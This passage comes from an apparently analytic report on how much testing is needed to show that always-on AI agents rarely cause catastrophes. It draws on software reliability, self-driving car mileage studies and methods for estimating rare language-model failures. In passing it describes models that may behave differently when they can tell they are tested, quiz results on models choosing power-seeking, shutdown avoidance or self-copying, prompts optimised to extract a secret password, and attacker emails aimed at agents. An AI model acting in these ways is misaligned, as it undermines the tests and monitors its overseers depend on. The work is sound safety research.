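Kaur also finds that, for common harms, a failure-free test provides more evidence than a single observed failure. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is the safer one, though weaker evidence than no failures.

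Below a certain harm rate, no affordable test helps much. Kaur assumes that developers can afford at most 100,000 prompts and requires a failure-free test to at least double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis. A test of that size can't meet this requirement for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. If a developer could afford ten times as many prompts, the boundary would fall to about 1 in 720,000.

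For always-on agents, 100,000 trials is a small number, because the example fleet makes that many runs in two and a half hours. The fleet's budget for catastrophic failures is one in 3.5 billion runs, almost 50,000 times lower than Kaur's boundary. At that level, a failure-free test of 100,000 runs would change the odds by about one part in 70,000.

Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more testing than putting an upper bound on the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Developers who judge a model by its marginal risk rely on such comparisons, but none of the eight suites is large enough to make them reliable, even for fairly common harms.

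Kaur recommends that developers who report seeing no harmful answers also publish the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 1 in 174 for a failure-free test of 520 prompts. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Skilled red-teaming, in which experts search for failures and adapt to the model's answers, may need far fewer trials if it reliably succeeds against unsafe models and fails against safe ones.

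### Earlier arguments from software reliability

Aircraft software engineers had reached similar conclusions by the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 units, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. The rule of three would require testing for three times as long without a failure.

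They then looked at ways to shorten the test, such as fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls and extrapolating. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and the last of these would take 340,000 years of testing to appear. The method saves little time because each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find.

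Another way is to run three separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't easily rule out such joint failures in very reliable programs. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

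An operator who divides a catastrophic budget among several safeguards has the same difficulty. If the monitor and the attempts to undo damage each fail one time in ten, as in the earlier example, the agents' own budget is 100 times larger and the failure-free test shrinks from 30 years of the fleet's work to 110 days. Testing the monitor is easier, because catching all of 29 harmful actions shows that it misses at most one in ten. This reduction in testing disappears if the safeguards share a weakness. Testers could check for one directly only by looking for cases in which all the safeguards fail at once, and those are as rare as the catastrophes.

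Butler and Finelli found one kind of system for which testing could work. If a system receives inputs rarely but needs little time to process each one, testers can run years' worth of inputs in much less time. With one input an hour and a tenth of a second to test each, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second.

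Always-on agents are closer to this exception than flight controls are. The agents in the example fleet sleep seven eighths of the time, and testers can skip the sleep by using a simulated clock, as Jin and colleagues did in *ReLiveGym*. This reduces the 300,000 agent-years to 37,500 years of active work, or 10.5 billion runs. At ten cents a run, the test would cost about a billion dollars. The largest AI companies could afford that once, but hardly for every new model version.

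Someone also has to decide whether each run did any harm. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100,000 would leave 105,000 runs for people to review. If it missed half the real failures, the test would have to be twice as long, because a failure-free record only limits the rate of failures that the grader can detect.

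In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their 1993 paper, which had made a broader case than Butler and Finelli's. They had found that testing, extrapolation from past repairs, backup systems and good engineering practice could each support only limited claims. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. That left regulators with three honest options: refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

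Twenty years later, they thought the argument still held. Computers had become fast and cheap enough for very long simulated tests, so the amount of testing mattered less. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was correct. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier one.

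Critics had drawn opposite conclusions from the 1993 paper. Some engineers thought that estimating failure probabilities for design faults wasted effort and tempted people to deceive themselves. Others argued that, since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, aviation regulators were right to certify software by the quality of its development process. Littlewood and Strigini reply that neither side can show its preferred practices make accidents rare enough without estimating how often accidents happen. This seems right, and it applies equally to an AI company that says its training methods make the chance of a catastrophic failure negligible.

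They also reject the common belief that they set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. For example, a billion-dollar test of an agent would change the limit.

If they rewrote the paper, their main change would probably be to put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a reliability claim, given doubts about its evidence and assumptions. They apply this to good engineering practice, which they think is evidence that a program has no faults at all, but little evidence of how often a faulty program will fail. Operators of always-on agents could apply the same reasoning to their simplest safeguards. A short program that blocks payments above a set amount may well contain no faults, but nobody could plausibly claim that of a large language model.

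### When the rule of three applies

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the statistical method itself, arguing that failure rates for software rest on unjustified assumptions. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the conditions of the method, which requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. This defends the mathematics, but an operator still has to show that its own fleet meets these conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe the IEC 61508 standard's guidance on the subject as sparse and sometimes misleading.

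The test inputs also have to resemble those in deployment. If an agent fails only on a kind of input that the test leaves out, a failure-free test puts no upper bound on its failure rate in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write, since the real messages came from ordinary use. But an always-on agent also responds to timers, incoming events and its own stored memory, which a list of single prompts doesn't reproduce. The agent also has to behave the same way in the test as in use, and a model that can tell it is being tested may not.

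Independence is hard to achieve even in an ordinary benchmark, because people often write many prompts from one template and a model tends to treat them alike. A few prompts can account for most of the failures, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation

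When each template has 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, dividing the total number of prompts by 3.4 gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. A benchmark of 520 prompts therefore carries about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a more exact model for published results.

Companies rarely publish enough data to make such a correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to produce a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were more harmful than the refusal. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt.

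Successive runs of one always-on agent share a memory, much as prompts from one template share wording, so their outcomes may be correlated. If the fleet's runs came in groups of 25 with the same correlation of 0.1, the failure-free testing required for its catastrophic-failure budget would grow from 300,000 agent-years to about a million.

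## The self-driving car argument about miles needed to show safety

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem about a decade earlier. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a test fleet can drive for years without showing whether its cars are safer than human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such a fleet would have to drive in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the report's lowest figure for fatalities, so we can now compare the argument with what happened.

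### The calculation

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence of safety.

Kalra and Paddock assume that every mile carries the same independent risk. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would then have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

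Real cars will sometimes kill people, so testers may want to estimate the death rate instead. The relative error of an estimate based on x deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √x. To get within 20% of the true rate, testers need (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is harder still. If h is the human fatality rate per mile and r is the cars' true rate, then:

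miles needed = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives testers an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Detecting that cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, smaller improvements take many more miles to detect, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

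To turn miles into years, Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

| What testers want to show | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
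| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

They conclude that developers can't show before release, through test driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They recommend adding simulations and pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Even these distances are underestimates, because they were calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

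### Objections to the mileage figures

The software engineering researcher Derek Jones thought the 400-year figure was "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the calculation concerns the decision whether to allow mass use. A regulator that lets 100,000 cars onto the road has already made that decision. Similarly, most large airliners have turned out to be very safe, but when a new type needs certification, nobody yet knows whether it will be one of the exceptions.

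Testers could also count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggests this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, because seat belts and airbags will stop most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. In a month, a hundred cars could drive the 1.6 million miles needed. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, adds that a car that is much better at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones.

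This works only if the ratio of deaths to crashes stays roughly the same. Human drivers have one death per 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill somebody, they would pass a test based on crashes and cause 50% more deaths. The ratio could easily change, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes of automated driving systems with those of human drivers, notes that any type of crash that falls by a larger percentage than the total becomes a smaller share of the remaining crashes. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% rarer than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% rarer.

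Miles also differ in difficulty. According to Driverless Future, interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of the fatal crashes, so a developer could collect safe miles quickly by staying on them. The website proposes counting hours of driving or intersections passed instead. Waymo still counts miles but adjusts the human benchmark, using human crashes on similar roads in the same counties and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. On this benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A car tested only in Phoenix might therefore crash more than three times as often in San Francisco. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

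Driverless Future also questions whether the average human driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting, and no society would accept machines that made comparable mistakes. A stricter standard would require more test miles. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, and if a regulator left those deaths out of the benchmark, the minimum failure-free test would grow from 275 million miles to roughly 470 million.

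### Starting with some confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the cars' mileage. Strigini finds this unrealistic, because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can begin with a degree of belief based on those precautions and update it with the test results. However, the usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor can rarely justify all these probabilities, so some are guesses, and when a test contains few failures or none, those guesses can determine the result.

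Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a belief that he or she can defend, and the method calculates the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. In their example, a developer tries to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that the developer has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation goes as follows:

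1. In the worst case, successful cars only just meet the target, while unsuccessful ones have a fatality rate just above the human rate. Much more dangerous cars would be easier to detect, because they would soon kill somebody.
2. The odds that the cars meet the target start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1.
3. Over 69 million miles, cars that meet the target have a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and cars at the human rate have a 47% chance. The first figure is 2.1 times the second, so a test of this length is enough.

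The general formula is:

miles needed = ln(19 ÷ prior odds) ÷ (human rate − target rate)

The prior confidence of 90% thus cuts the test from 275 million miles to 69 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident that the cars meet the target needs 476 million. The classical and Bayesian tests require the same mileage at a prior confidence of about 50%. However, the classical test limits the chance that cars worse than human drivers would pass, while the Bayesian test gives the probability that the cars meet the target.

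The argument then depends on what justifies the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be safe. Even with strong prior confidence, the method doesn't support claims that go beyond the developer's original target. It also requires far more miles than the classical analysis once people have died. After 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion to show a fatality rate 20% below the human one.

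### What the driverless miles show

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles with the adjusted human benchmark:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are statistically significant, and an independent study also supports the figure for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an announcement from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, though the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was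 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often drove empty, which put fewer people at risk of injury. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. Empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injury crashes, because the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

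Waymo has not shown a significant difference in deaths. It considers its mileage too low to show one and doesn't report fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would have fallen just short of 95% confidence. Waymo was already driving over 4 million miles a week earlier, so it probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026, which is enough only if nobody has died.

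The billions of miles in the RAND table apply to cars that are only slightly better than human drivers. If Waymo's fatality rate is 80% below the human rate, close to its result for injury crashes, it would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths in about 580 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock were still right that developers couldn't produce this evidence before release, since Waymo has been collecting it while running a public taxi service.

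The data also allow a check on Bishop's proposal to count lesser crashes. In the human benchmark, about one in 18 injury crashes involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only about three were. An estimate based on injury crashes would have been too pessimistic. Three is a small number, however, and checking the ratio required a very large number of miles.

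### Deploying in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the developer's position as circular. Only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. The usual response is to start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong.

Aircraft manufacturers do something similar, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains. The Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might cover only 1,000. Those tests can't justify confidence in the whole service life of an aircraft type, but together with evidence of careful development, they can justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, the longer record justifies confidence in the next six months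 with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put this on a mathematical footing. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the chance of an accident stays below a chosen limit. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's software will never cause an accident, and assumes the worst about the remaining 10%. The worst failure rate is a moderate one, because a high rate would already have caused an accident and a very low rate would hardly ever cause one. Here is the highest possible chance of an accident in the next stage, whatever distance the cars have already driven safely:

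| Length of the next stage | Chance of an accident, at most |
|---|---|
| Equal to all safe driving so far | 2.6% |
| Three times as long | 4.9% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% |

With a limit of 5%, each stage can be about three times as long as all the driving before it. A fleet that has driven 1 million miles safely could pass a billion miles after five more stages. The horizon is measured in miles, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If an operator triples the number of cars, a stage three times as long as all the previous driving takes no more time than that driving did.

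This approach supports a claim about a limited period, which is much easier to justify than a claim about a very low failure rate. But it can't supply the initial 90% confidence, and if that confidence is misplaced, other people on the road bear the consequences. Supporters of early deployment reply that delay also leads to deaths when the alternative is human driving. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured rapid adoption for this reason, and notes that it raises the ethical question of transferring risk between present and future users.

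### What happens when the software changes

The calculation for staged deployment assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because separate results for each would have less statistical power. Its 271 million miles are therefore evidence about an average of many versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed to show it was safe. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version.

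In that last case, the assessor demands a longer test despite having more evidence than before, because the original 90% confidence applied to the old version. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Miles driven by the old version can't rule out the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it dangerous.

Moving to a new setting has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car handles 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. With no record from the old setting, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, and further evidence from there adds very little.

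Updates should usually make cars safer. Driverless Future argues that a constant failure rate is the wrong model, because a developer who finds a fault in one car can correct it in all of them at once. But the correction may not work. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, as Chen reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the cars kept driving for almost a year afterwards. To judge it, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped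 school bus before and after the correction.

### How far agents resemble cars

Agents are easier than cars to test in large numbers. To test 10,000 cars at once, a developer has to build them all, whereas 10,000 copies of an agent can run on rented computers. Simulation is also likely to be more realistic for agents. Waymo, which by 2020 had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads, has to imitate weather and the movements of pedestrians in its simulator. An agent under test can use the same email program and command line as in real work, although testers still have to simulate the people who answer its emails.

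Agents are harder to compare with people than self-driving cars are. Good traffic statistics show roughly how many people human drivers kill per mile, but nobody has comparable figures for how often office workers delete a hospital's records or send confidential files to a stranger. An operator could measure human error rates for common tasks such as paying invoices, but it can't test whether agents are 20% better than people at avoiding catastrophes. Instead, it has to decide how often a catastrophe would be acceptable and defend that choice.

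Agents also lack a unit as convenient as the mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents involving self-driving cars by the miles that companies drove autonomously in California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is approximate because some of the incidents happened outside California. For agents, there appears to be no public total of actions or agent-hours, so a rising number of incidents could mean that agents are getting worse or that more of them are running.

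Operators can at least keep detailed records of their own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that allows or blocks each movement a car plans. A log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions without recording whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. The paper found that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A monitor for agents makes the same two kinds of error, and its operator should record them separately.

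Agents also work in less stable conditions than self-driving cars. Roads and traffic laws change slowly, but a user can connect an agent to a new bank account in a minute, and attackers can adapt their messages to the agent's behavior. An agent's record with one set of tools may therefore be an even weaker guide to its safety with another than a car's record in Phoenix is to its safety in San Francisco.

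The biggest difference is probably how quickly the evidence expires. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and needed about six years to approach RAND's lowest figure for fatalities. AI developers often replace a model within months. Applied to the example fleet, which may have one catastrophic failure in 100,000 agent-years, Zhao and colleagues' method gives these results:

| Situation | Failure-free work needed from the whole fleet |
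|---|---|
| No prior confidence (classical test) | 30 years |
| 90% confidence that the agents are 100 times better than the budget requires | 7.5 years |
| New model after those 7.5 years, with 99% confidence that it is no worse | 2 more years |
| New model after those 7.5 years, with 80% confidence that it is no worse | 18.5 more years |

Even an assessor who is almost certain that a new model is no worse would need to see it work for two years without failure, and by then the developer would probably have replaced it again. An operator that always uses the latest model will never build up an adequate safety record for catastrophic failures. It could keep an older, unchanged model for tasks that can do irreversible harm and give each new model only work that people can undo. The older model would still need years of safe operation, and it might be less capable or easier to attack than its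 successors.

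## Estimating failure rates too low to appear in tests

A pass/fail test with no failures doesn't distinguish runs in which the agent came close to doing harm from runs in which harm was never likely. Testers can learn more about language models because a model chooses each word at random, using probabilities it calculates. They can test the model on the same situation thousands of times, read some of the probabilities directly, or alter the model so that it fails more often.

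Researchers have estimated failure rates that ordinary tests are too small to show. Some extrapolate from near-failures, while others make failures more common and then adjust the estimate to account for the change. OpenAI replays real conversations through a new model before releasing it.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A model that answers a query safely once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to the same query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by asking the same query many times. For one particular answer, they can calculate the probability without sampling.

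Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones, so the worst query a model receives tends to get worse as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts how fast this happens. The maxima of many different distributions tend towards one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel. It implies a straight line in the upper tail:

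log(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b

Here s is the score −log(−log p), and p is the elicitation probability. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁴. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries become ten times rarer. Because the line is straight, the exponent keeps falling by a third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 at one query in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts,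 although no query in the test is likely to have produced one in a single attempt.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

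Some of the forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained the key information, which meant sampling at least 100 answers to each query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time. In another experiment, closer to the work of agents, the researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions, each with its own job and personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking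 power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model may act differently with real tools than it does in a quiz.

An operator usually wants to know the chance of at least one failure across all runs, not just how bad the worst situation is. Jones and colleagues forecast this too, with an average error of about a factor of 20. They found the chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

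The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the forecasts against real data. The example fleet's budget for catastrophic failures is one in 3.5 billion runs. To forecast a rate that low by extrapolating by the same factor, a developer would have to test 3.5 million different situations. At 100 attempts per situation and ten cents per run, this would cost $35 million, compared with about a billion dollars for the failure-free test. But the developer would get only a forecast, without the 95% confidence that the failure-free test provides.

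### When extrapolation fails

Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) shows mathematically when these forecasts go wrong. Fitting a line to the few highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer error. This is consistent with the earlier finding that only a third of forecasts were too low.

The dangerous exception is a rare kind of situation in which the model often fails, and which appears in deployment but not in the test. The line then describes only ordinary situations. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case from small grid mazes where a program had to reach a goal and avoid traps. About one maze in 670 was full of traps. The test set contained 0.15 of these mazes on average, so usually none, while the deployment set had about three.

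In a second constructed case, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts were optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the forecast chance that the most successful prompt would extract the password was 35%, but the true figure was 93%.

Always-on agents probably face many situations like this. Suppose one run in 10 million begins with an email from a skilled attacker. A test of a million runs drawn from the same traffic has a 90% chance of containing no such email, but the example fleet would receive about 35 a year. The developer could not use the line to predict how the agent responds to these emails, however carefully they measured its behaviour in the other runs.

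Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In the simplest version, models often became more predictable by getting worse, so the researchers blocked any change that would raise a risk. With that restriction, the squared forecast error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, and the model also leaked the password less. But the models were small, and the researchers designed the rare attacks themselves, so they knew what the training had to include. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied so much between measures that no single correction would suit them all.

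### Making failures more common

Importance sampling avoids waiting for rare failures. Testers sample from an altered model that fails often, then give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

This works because testers can calculate how likely each model was to write any particular answer. They don't know the total probability of all the harmful answers, since there are far too many to list.

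Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder, and there are only two harmful responses, deleting the backups and emailing the files to a stranger. Testers take 1,000 samples from an altered model that gives each of these responses 5% of the time:

| Harmful response | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Times seen in 1,000 samples | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backups | 9 in 10 million | 5% | 0.000018 | 50 | 0.0009 |
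| Emails the files | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 0.000002 | 50 | 0.0001 |

The weights add up to 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives one in a million, which is the original model's true failure rate. Testers would need about 65 million samples to estimate it as precisely by plain sampling.

The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces. Suppose a third harmful response, overwriting the files, has a probability of 4 in a million under the original model and 10 in a million under the altered one. The true failure rate is then 5 in a million. In 1,000 samples, this response has a 99% chance of never appearing, which leaves the estimate at about one in a million. If it does appear, its weight is 0.4 and the estimate jumps to about 400 in a million, 80 times too high. The estimate is correct on average but too low in almost every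 test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can occur even when the altered model produces plenty of failures.

### Experiments with altered models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They took the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, one of the test suites that Kaur examined, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers per request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

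The researchers created the altered models with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers. A stronger push produces more harm but makes the answers less like those the original model would give. The researchers therefore blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words, and searched for the combination that gave the most stable estimates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

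The researchers compared their estimates with plain sampling and left out requests for which plain sampling found no harm. Some of their estimates are far too low for this comparison to confirm. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion.

That estimate also applies only to one exact wording. When another model reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to trick Phi-4, the highest probability among the new versions was 1.5 in 1,000. If users chose among all 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be more than 10 million times the estimate for the original. A precise estimate for one situation is therefore a poor guide to how often a fleet will fail across millions of them. Angell and colleagues deal with this by estimating the probability for many wordings.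 They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, with good results.

In a forum report from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests by extrapolating from altered versions that comply more often. They blend the word probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses such requests, measure how often various blends comply, and extend the trend to the original model. For example, if compliance with a request falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share of the blend rises from 60% to 70% to 80%, the original should comply about once in 100,000 attempts.

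This method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling and outperformed importance sampling. But the comparison measured only how well each method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with, so a method could do well and still misjudge the rates. Pernice and Aranguri also observed the straight line in only one small model, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

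### Searching from the original model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics that doesn't require an altered model. They studied a tiny model that writes children's stories and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a story the model has written, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
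2. Keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours harder text.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, gradually strengthening the preference.
4. Combine the stories from all stages, with weights that remove the effect of the preference.

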